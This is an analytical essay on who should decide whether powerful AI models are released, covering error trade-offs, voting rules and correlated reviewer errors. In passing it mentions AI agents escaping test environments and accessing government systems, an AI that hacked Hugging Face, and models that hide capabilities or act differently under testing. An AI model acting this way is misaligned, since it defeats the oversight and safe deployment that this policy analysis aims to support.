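# Centralized and distributed gatekeeping for AI releases

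## The release decision, who makes it, and the two ways to get it wrong

Gatekeeping for AI releases means deciding whether a powerful AI model or a dangerous research result should leave the organization that produced it, and in what form. A gatekeeper is a person or body that can allow or stop a release. A reviewer is a person or body that examines a model or result and reports a judgement, and may or may not have the power to stop a release. Much of the debate is about whether society does better to rely on one trusted reviewer, typically a government agency, or on many independent ones.

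The question became urgent in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it considered the model's ability to find serious software flaws too dangerous. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive attributed the White House's move away from a hands-off approach to that announcement. The British and American governments have since had to work out who should test such models first, and whether anyone besides the developer should be able to block a release.

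### What a developer can do, and undo

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws or helping with laboratory biology. The developer has roughly four options. It can keep the model internal, give it to selected partners, sell access while running the model on its own servers, or publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but make the model harder to control.

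Release options differ most in whether the developer can reverse them. As long as the weights stay on machines it controls, the developer can cut off a customer, limit how fast anyone uses the model, watch for suspicious activity, or shut the service down. Once it releases the weights openly, it loses these controls and cannot recall the model, even if it later publishes a safer one. Nobody can track the copies, and as Solaiman points out, a user with a downloaded model can more easily erode or disable its safety controls.

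Withdrawing access only stops further use, so an attacker who found a flaw last week still knows about it. A reversible release can also become irreversible without the developer choosing it. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by letting people use a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Keeping a model internal is the easiest choice to reverse, but it still carries some risk. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps in Britain's rules, and its summary mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A gatekeeper who reviews models only at release will miss harms of that kind.

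### Wrongful release and wrongful block

A wrongful release is one whose harm exceeds its benefit. For example, suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at biology. Students and researchers benefit, but someone removes the model's refusals and gets the practical help they needed to spread a dangerous pathogen, and the deaths outweigh the benefits.

A wrongful block holds back a release whose benefit would exceed its harm. For example, if a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, a rural hospital might keep running a system with a flaw the model would have caught, and criminals might find that flaw by other means. The American government takes this possibility seriously. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get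 access to such tools.

Both definitions concern how things turn out, so a careful gatekeeper can commit either error without being at fault. What it can control is how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the gatekeeper's probability that a release would prove harmful, *L* the net loss if it does, and *G* the net gain if it does not, both measured against holding the model back. Releasing is the better bet when

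(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, the gatekeeper should release only when it puts the chance of harm below 10 percent. Now suppose that the developer sells access instead of publishing weights, and that shutting the service down at the first sign of trouble would prevent nine-tenths of the loss. *L* falls to 0.9 × *G*, and the threshold rises to about 53 percent. So the same evidence about the same model can justify selling access and rule out publishing the weights. (These numbers are invented, and they assume the gain is equal in both cases. Open weights may well bring a larger gain, since outsiders can study and adapt the model.)

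The same arithmetic shows why it matters whose losses the gatekeeper counts. A developer that kept the whole gain and bore a tenth of the loss would publish the weights at any risk below 53 percent, although the public would want it to stop at 10 percent. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said in a radio interview, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the costs of developers' unsafe decisions are "borne by the American people". Developers can also be too cautious, because they capture only part of the benefit of what they release, and a company worried about lawsuits may withhold a model that the public would be glad to have.

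Wrongful releases are also much easier to see than wrongful refusals. OpenAI faces a class action because its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a gatekeeper withholds a model that would have protected a hospital, nobody will sue, because nobody can tell which hospital it was. A gatekeeper that is held responsible only for visible errors will therefore tend to block too much, unless something else, such as revenue or political pressure, pushes it towards release.

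### Searching, judging and stopping

"One reviewer or many" runs together three jobs that need not go to the same people.

Searching means finding out what a model can do and how its safeguards fail, including which ways of prompting it, called jailbreaks, get past them. Extra searchers help because only one of them has to find a danger for all of them to know about it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But each extra tester is also one more place from which such a version could leak.

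Judging means deciding how bad the findings are, and test results alone do not settle this. Two reviewers can disagree about the same score on a hacking test because one has a lone amateur in mind and the other a foreign intelligence service. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, made this point when he called on the American testing institute to publish what it is testing for, "not just who it's testing with".

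The third job is holding the power to stop a release. Adding people to this job can improve or worsen decisions, depending on the rule for combining their judgements. If any one of several developers can release a comparable model alone, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Giving each of several reviewers a veto has the opposite effect, because the most cautious reviewer then decides.

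Several organizations can test a model while only one decides whether to release it, as happened with Mythos. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what AI models can do, both tested the model, but Anthropic alone decided to withhold it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Its findings came out six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

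The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US government's testing institute assessed the model. The institute could warn American users about what it found, but it could not recall the weights. In that case, the authority to release is spread across every developer in the world able to build a similar model, even if only a few bodies do the testing.

### Who does which job in late 2026

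The laboratories are the first gatekeepers. Each leading laboratory has a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities would worry it and what safeguards it would then require. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that adds an outside check. Each company will adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism.

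The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after deployment. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government says the findings help companies make their own deployment decisions. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". That could change, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had tabled a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. But in mid-November the Commons committee still said Britain lacked both statutory access to models and a power to stop.

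The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name since the autumn is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, NIST describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and claims no power over releases. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which limits how much it can search for risks regardless of its legal powers.

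The National Security Agency (NSA) handles classified work, and its director decides under Executive Order 14409 which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, depend on what developers choose to share before a model is public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and Illinois will also require outside audits, but neither state examines models before release.

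| Who | Searching | Judging | Legal power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, under their own frameworks | Test their own models, with the fullest access | Apply thresholds they wrote | Power to block, for their own models only |
| AISI (UK) | Tests models before and after release | Reports findings, certifies nothing | Advice, on voluntary access |
| CAISI (US) | Runs unclassified evaluations | Assesses national security risks | Advice, on voluntary access |
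| US national security agencies | Run classified tests of hacking ability | NSA director designates covered models | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, no licensing power under the order |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Test what developers share or sell | Give their own assessments | Advice, on voluntary access |
| State laws such as California's | None | Left to developers, who must publish their frameworks | Duties to disclose and report, no power to block |

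Only the maker, in the first row, has the power to block a release. Authority over any single model is therefore as centralized as it can be, but authority across all models of similar ability is widely distributed because each maker decides separately. Someone who calls the present system too centralized and someone who calls it a free-for-all may be describing the same facts.

Legal power is also an imperfect guide to influence. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models to come before AISI's. The administration put this to the companies as a request. It had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). When a developer grants access voluntarily,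 that access can also depend on the goodwill of the developer's government.

### The case for one gatekeeper and the case for many

Those who want a public gatekeeper usually begin with developers' conflict of interest. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, in an interview that The Star published. He said that job belongs to democratic institutions. Governments also have some of the necessary expertise. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has written that companies cannot run tests tied to national security alone. A single body could hold every developer to the same standard, and voters would know whom to blame when it made a wrong decision.

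The case for many reviewers rests on distrust of concentrated power. Solaiman argues that a handful of rich companies already shape what AI systems do and whom they serve, that restricting access adds to their power, and that the fewer perspectives go into a system, the more likely it is to fail people its makers did not consider. A government gatekeeper draws similar suspicion. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post that the NSA makes its designations through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Trump has offered a looser version of the distributed view, predicting that the companies will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That is the weakest form of the argument, since companies racing to sell similar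 products have similar reasons to be lenient about the same risks.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because they are often talking about different tasks. Sunak objects to companies judging themselves, which is no reason to limit the number of outside testers. Solaiman's point about missing perspectives is a good reason to have many people test and judge models, but a much weaker reason to let each of them publish weights on their own authority, since a single mistake affects everyone else. The hard disagreement is over the veto. A single public gatekeeper can stop a release that every company would have allowed, and if it is wrong, no second gatekeeper can let the model through.

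## How the decision rule changes the error rate

Adding a second gatekeeper makes wrongful releases more likely if either one can release a model alone, and wrongful blocks more likely if both must approve. Both effects occur even when both gatekeepers are careful and want what is best for the public.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone. In one of its invented cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing might help people prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known. In another,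 twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols, and one goes ahead even though the other nineteen decide against it.

The paper also gives real examples. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

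The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions. If many people bid on an oil field and their estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated its value. Similarly, if many people could release something, whoever releases it has probably underestimated the harm.

The mathematical version is short. Let *V* be the true value of a release to the public, negative if it would do more harm than good. Each actor sees *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and releases if the result is above zero. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that *V* is −1. An actor goes wrong only if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. The probability that at least one of *n* actors releases is

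1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Actors who could release | Probability that at least one does, when *V* = −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

The table assumes that no actor is biased. If commercial pressure made each of five developers overrate a release by half a standard deviation, the probability would rise from 0.58 to 0.84.

Having many actors makes a good release much more likely. If *V* were +1, a single actor would wrongly hold back with probability 0.16, but five would all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this opposite of the curse: if a single state finds a way to handle the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and shares it, other states will probably adopt it. So it makes sense to let anyone publish a safety method and still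 worry about letting anyone publish a dangerous model.

The relevant actors are all those who *could* release a system, including people nobody has heard of. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that one individual who unleashes a capable AI agent without safeguards could be enough to cause a loss of control. Some such people would be malicious. The unilateralist's curse doesn't explain their actions, but it implies that screening them out would still leave a serious risk if enough well-meaning people could act.

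### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to apply it.

The most obvious remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If a laboratory knows why four others held back a similar model, it may change its mind. But the laboratories may not know who else has such a model, and sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous, as with the HIV strain. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

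Actors can also reduce the error rate without communicating. Each actor asks what the release would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since that is the only case in which its own decision to release changes anything. An actor that favors release when all the others don't has probably overestimated the value, so it should require a higher estimate before acting. Suppose that five actors want to lower the group's chance of a wrongful release from 0.58 to the 0.16 of a single actor. Each one's chance must fall to about 0.034, because 1 − (1 − 0.034)⁵ is about 0.16. If *V* is −1, each actor must release only when its estimated benefit is above about 0.8 standard deviations, instead of above zero.

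The higher bar blocks few good releases. If *V* is +1, five actors using it still release about 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for one actor with the ordinary bar. Five actors who correct for the curse therefore make fewer errors overall than a single gatekeeper of the same ability, because the group makes five independent assessments of the evidence.

The right bar depends on what kinds of release come up. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar when true values are centred on zero and have the same spread as the errors, and found it was 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They doubt that people can set the bar this well in practice, because each actor would have to know how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are. A single holdout can also undo much of the benefit. If four of the five actors adopt the higher bar and the fifth ignores it, the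 chance of a wrongful release goes back up from 0.16 to 0.27.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" finally proposes that people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group or to one of its members, or "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because only one person's errors would then count. This supports having a single gatekeeper, which can reduce wrongful releases without being wiser than the people it overrules. But the rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased.

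Bostrom and colleagues prefer other rules, such as deferring to existing laws and institutions, or holding a majority vote. In the example above, a majority vote among five actors has a 3 percent chance of a wrongful release when *V* is −1 and the same chance of a wrongful block when *V* is +1. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to guess how it would go. Where no institution exists, the people concerned can create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines.

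If each country defers to its own law, however, the most permissive country decides for everyone. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who gave up developing the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the laboratories with the most dangerous models, for example, would exclude any company that had refused to build one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, says in a note that if the vote is widened, outsiders may be unable to judge a dangerous secret without being told it.

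### When any one reviewer can block

The same problem arises in reverse when a release needs everyone's approval. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to free him if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused, so he stayed there. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

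*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) argues that anyone worried about the curse should worry about unilateral censorship as well as unilateral publication. A reviewer who blocks a post that every other reviewer considers fine is acting unilaterally, just as an author is when publishing something that everyone else considers harmful. One commenter replied that this is no objection to having reviewers, since they can decide by vote.

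Suppose three reviewers examine every model and their errors are independent. Each reviewer approves a dangerous model with probability *a* = 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability *b* = 0.1. A model is "dangerous" if releasing it would do more harm than good, and "safe" otherwise.

| Rule | Wrongful release, if the model is dangerous | Wrongful block, if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | *a* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.1 |
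| Any of three may release | 1 − (1 − *a*)³ = 0.488 | *b*³ = 0.001 |
| Two of three must approve | 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³ = 0.104 | 3*b*²(1 − *b*) + *b*³ = 0.028 |
| All three must approve | *a*³ = 0.008 | 1 − (1 − *b*)³ = 0.271 |

The reviewers and their tests are the same in the last three rows, yet the chance of letting out a dangerous model ranges from nearly one in two to less than one in a hundred. Requiring two of three improves on a single reviewer in both columns. The other two rules improve one column at the expense of the other, and under unanimity more than a quarter of safe models stay locked up because somebody raised a false alarm. (The recall of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 may be a case of one alarm stopping a release.)

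*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) describes the same trade-off in economics. It compares two ways of organizing people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, a project can go ahead if any one of several independent decision-makers accepts it, as when an entrepreneur turned down by one bank gets a loan from another. In a hierarchy, a project must be accepted at every level. A polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects but rejects fewer good ones. Which structure does better depends on how common bad projects are and how much each kind of error costs.

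"Centralized" can therefore mean two different things. An agency where one official decides corresponds to the first row of the table, while an agency that requires signatures from a technical team, a legal team and the director corresponds to the last row, even though outsiders see a single body. The second agency could wrongly block releases nearly three times as often as the first.

### How much each error costs

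The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the figures in the table. Suppose the three reviewers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. If two of the three must approve, about 10 dangerous models are released and about 25 safe ones are blocked. If all three must approve, only about one dangerous model is released, but about 244 safe ones are blocked. Moving to unanimity prevents about 9.6 wrongful releases and causes about 219 extra wrongful blocks, or roughly 23 for each wrongful release prevented. Unanimity is worth it only if a wrongful release does more than about 23 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

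Letting any one reviewer approve a release is better than requiring two of three only if a wrongful release does less than about 0.63 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Two of three is the best of the three rules between that ratio and the higher one at which unanimity becomes better. For example, a majority rule is best for a release whose possible loss is nine times its possible gain, and requiring unanimity would roughly double the average loss.

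The answer changes a great deal with how common dangerous models are. If a share *q* of the models is dangerous, unanimity beats two of three when the cost of a wrongful release, divided by the cost of a wrongful block, is greater than

((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (0.271 − 0.028) / (0.104 − 0.008), or about 2.5 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

A ratio above 2.5 is enough when half the models are dangerous, but it has to exceed about 250 when only one in a hundred is. So it would be reasonable to require unanimity for models that have already shown alarming abilities in biology and a majority for routine updates, even if a wrongful release would do the same harm in both cases.

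Ratios well above 23 are plausible for some releases of open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on computers that nobody monitors. Even if only a limited group received the weights, authorities would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made further copies. The case for unanimity is weaker when the developer can still shut down the service.

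The ratio is harder to measure than to reason about. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing open weights, lists records that would have to be kept as decisions are made, including how often developers' services refuse legitimate defensive work, how long defenders take to deploy a fix, whether users have substitutes, and what it costs to remove a model's guardrails. Without such records, disputes about the voting rule will often come from different guesses at the ratio.

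If unanimity blocks too much and a majority lets too much through, another option is to add reviewers without requiring all of them to approve. Suppose five reviewers of the same quality examine each model and four must approve. The chance of a wrongful release is then about 0.007, slightly lower than under unanimity among three, and the chance of a wrongful block falls from 0.271 to 0.081. The extra reviews take time and money and increase the risk of a leak. For this reason, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treat a committee's size and the level of agreement it needs as one problem, weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

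All this assumes that a block stops the release. A commenter on Davis's post noted that a veto often just moves the decision elsewhere, and that after a United Nations veto, for example, another coalition of countries can still act. Similarly, other people replicated the language model GPT-2 in 2019 while OpenAI was still holding back the full version. When several developers have comparable models, any one of them may release its own, even if the others' internal rules block theirs.

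Suppose that five developers have equivalent models and each asks three independent reviewers. If each developer releases when two of its three reviewers approve, the chance that at least one wrongly releases a dangerous model is 0.42. If each requires all three to approve, that chance falls to 0.04, and the chance that all five wrongly hold back a safe model is about 0.001. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring unanimity is then better than requiring two of three, even if a wrongful release is no worse than a wrongful block. A rule that would be much too strict for a single global gatekeeper can therefore be right for one developer among many. This assumes that the developers' errors are independent and that the public is nearly as well off with one release as with five.

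### Reviewers who vote strategically

The calculations so far also assume that reviewers vote as their own evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that under a unanimity rule, sensible jurors may vote against their own evidence. In the paper's model, requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury gets larger.

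The same reasoning applies to reviewers of AI models, with approval in place of conviction. Suppose all three reviewers must approve a release, and one of them finds something worrying. Her vote affects the outcome only if the other two approve, since otherwise the model is blocked. If they do approve, their tests probably found nothing, which suggests that her finding is a false alarm. With the error rates above, and if one model in ten is dangerous, the chance that this model is dangerous given one bad result and two good ones is only about 4 percent. If the possible loss from releasing a dangerous model is nine times the possible gain from releasing a safe one, she should favor release whenever the chance of danger is below 10 percent, so she approves despite her own finding.

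But her colleagues can reason in the same way, and then their approval no longer shows that their tests found nothing. In equilibrium, each reviewer with a bad result approves about 15 percent of the time. The chance of a wrongful release is then 0.034, four times what it would be if everyone voted on their own evidence, while the chance of a wrongful block falls only from 0.271 to 0.233. With twelve reviewers instead of three, each reviewer with a bad result approves about 76 percent of the time, and both errors become more common. The chance of a wrongful release rises to 0.077 and the chance of a wrongful block to 0.253.

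With three reviewers, this temptation disappears once a wrongful release is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful block. Unanimity becomes better than two of three at the same ratio, because both depend on whether one bad result out of three should stop a release. So if the three reviewers agree on how much worse a wrongful release is, strategic voting undermines unanimity only when a majority rule would have been better anyway. If they disagree, as reviewers from different organizations may well do, those who consider the rule too strict will still be tempted to vote strategically.

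Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's, sometimes letting them deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports later experiments with larger juries, in which people again voted strategically but generally less than the theory predicts. People seem to vote strategically often enough to matter, but the warning that unanimity will let more harmful releases through than majority rule looks too strong for small groups.

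Talking before the vote should help, since a reviewer who can describe a worrying result has less reason to guess what the others saw. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), however, Feddersen says that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Puca, Saral and Sepe found that the differences between voting rules become small when communication is free. When it is costly, "consensus unanimity" often does best because it gives people more reason to share what they know. Under this rule, the group must agree in either direction, as many juries must. In a release decision, one refusal is usually enough to hold the model back, and the person who refuses need not persuade anybody, so the good result for juries may not carry over to AI. Barriers to communication are also a concern where one reviewer's tests are classified and another's are not.

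A group may get some of the benefit of a veto without requiring unanimity. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe tested majority rule with veto power for each member and found that it did better than unanimity. A member with weak doubts can vote against a proposal without vetoing it, and save the veto for strong evidence. In an AI release decision, a reviewer could then record a mildly worrying test result without having to either ignore it or stop the release. But Bouton and colleagues also found that how the rule is presented can change how people vote, so the written instructions to reviewers would matter too.

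### Whether lone action has done more good than harm

The arithmetic might matter little in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. In his example, a researcher uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug, but also gets a warning of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society gains when entrepreneurs try ideas that the majority considers worthless.

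Both examples assume that the mistake can be caught later. Giving a model to outside testers is like passing the malaria drug along, while publishing its weights is more like putting the drug on sale with no way to recall it. Armstrong says the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, because society has not yet built protections there. He put future AI in all three categories but excluded the AI of 2016. That exclusion is out of date now that a developer can withhold a model because of its hacking ability and no public body in Britain or the United States has a clear legal power to block its release.

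A more direct objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear that the principle of conformity would have made the past better, since mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam. Most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have gone against it. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also wrote that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

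"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that lone action has sometimes done good. People may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures. Daniel Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the American public, which was affected by the Vietnam War but could not leak the Pentagon Papers. And past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, the principle of conformity would have done harm in Galileo's time but could still do good in modern science, where researchers win prizes for being first.

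The 2013 version adds that humanity may simply have been lucky. If the outcomes of its many gambles were all linked to whether science in general turned out well, they were closer to one large bet than to thousands of small ones, so luck could more plausibly explain why they paid off. That would make the historical record much weaker evidence about the next bet. This is a fair point, but showing that the past could have been luck is not evidence that it was.

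*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* takes the historical concession much further. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. It argues that punishment, loyalty, the urge to conform and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold back far too many people, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It also argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the danger.

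Several of these examples fit the curse poorly. Tubman and Schindler were up against people with opposing aims, while the model is about people who share an aim but disagree about the facts. A commenter on the post made a similar point about Ellsberg and Galileo. Petrov is best known for judging in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He is an example of one person stopping something, so his case supports giving individuals some power to block. Another commenter noted that earlier inventors mostly affected only when an invention arrived, since someone else would soon have made the machine gun, whereas some future inventions could leave no chance of recovery.

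The post's argument against general caution is stronger. If most lone initiatives are small and easy to reverse, discouraging all of them to prevent a few disasters would do more harm than good, as the comparison above also shows. But the post's claim that well-meaning people are a minor danger seems weakest for AI. The curse applies there because only a few developers can release the most capable models, they generally say that they want to benefit the public, and they disagree about how dangerous their models are.

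Conformity can also strengthen groups that are already powerful. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving. Society is better off if each boss acts on his own judgement. A norm that AI companies should defer to one another before releasing anything could prevent a reckless release, but it could also help a few companies agree to keep useful technology from everyone else. Including people outside the industry in the decision would reduce that risk.

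One commenter on the post suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" to keep the benefits of dissent. Agreement among people who formed their own views is much stronger evidence than agreement among people who all followed the same leader. If reviewers feel pressure to conform in what they believe, and not just in what they do, their votes stop being independent, and a majority or supermajority rule may no longer have a low error rate.

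## When reviewers share the same errors

The error rates in the previous section, and much of the case for having many reviewers, depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the same test result misleads all of them, ten approvals may be little more reliable than one.

### How a group can do better than its members

About 800 visitors to a fair in Plymouth tried to guess the weight of an ox, and the English statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of their guesses in 1907. According to Delaware Public Media (2018), the guesses missed the true weight of 1,198 pounds by 37 pounds on average, but the median guess missed by only 9. Wallis, in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly. This is the classic example of the "wisdom of crowds", in which guesses that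 are too high cancel out guesses that are too low.

The errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose a faulty sign at the fair had led every visitor to guess 50 pounds too high. The average of 800 guesses would then have been about 50 pounds too high, and another 800 visitors would not have helped.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a related result about yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose that each of *n* people is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, that their errors are independent, and that they decide by majority. For an odd *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

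C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. This probability rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: people are equally competent, do better than chance, choose between exactly two options, and vote without influence from one another or from any outside factor. Release decisions often don't meet the two-option condition, since a developer can also offer limited access. Failing to meet the other conditions is more serious. If each person is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2 percent of the time. Reviewers who are reliable overall could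 be this bad at judging one kind of model, such as one that conceals what it can do, and adding more of them would then make the group more likely to be wrong.

### Why separate reviewers go wrong together

People can vote in isolation and still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes usually have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared methods, or a noisy room that distracts everybody. Putting reviewers in separate offices stops them from copying each other, but they can still share evidence and methods.

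In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the shared evidence as an ideal observer would. If ten jurors have voted to acquit a guilty defendant, the eleventh will probably do the same, because the evidence is probably misleading. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points towards the truth, and goes no higher. So if a developer's test results are misleading for one model in ten, even a thousand reviewers who see only those results will misjudge one model in ten.

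Condorcet's theorem requires errors to be independent and people to do better than chance, but these two conditions rarely hold together. If we look separately at each set of cases with the same common causes, the remaining errors are independent, but some of those sets consist of misleading cases, in which most people do worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem under weaker conditions, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

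Reviewers of AI models share many causes of error. They may run the same public test suites, so every report misses any attack that the tests leave out. They may all have only a few weeks with the model (30 days at most for American agencies), and so would all tend to miss dangers that take months to discover. They also start from the developer's documents, which direct their attention to the risks the developer thought of.

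A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could mislead every reviewer, however carefully each one works. Reviewers with thousands of test transcripts to score may also use a language model as a grader. Two institutes that use the same grader could publish separate reports with the same mistakes.

### The effective number of reviewers

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that each of *n* reviewers scores a model's danger with an error of variance *s*², and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average score is

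*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

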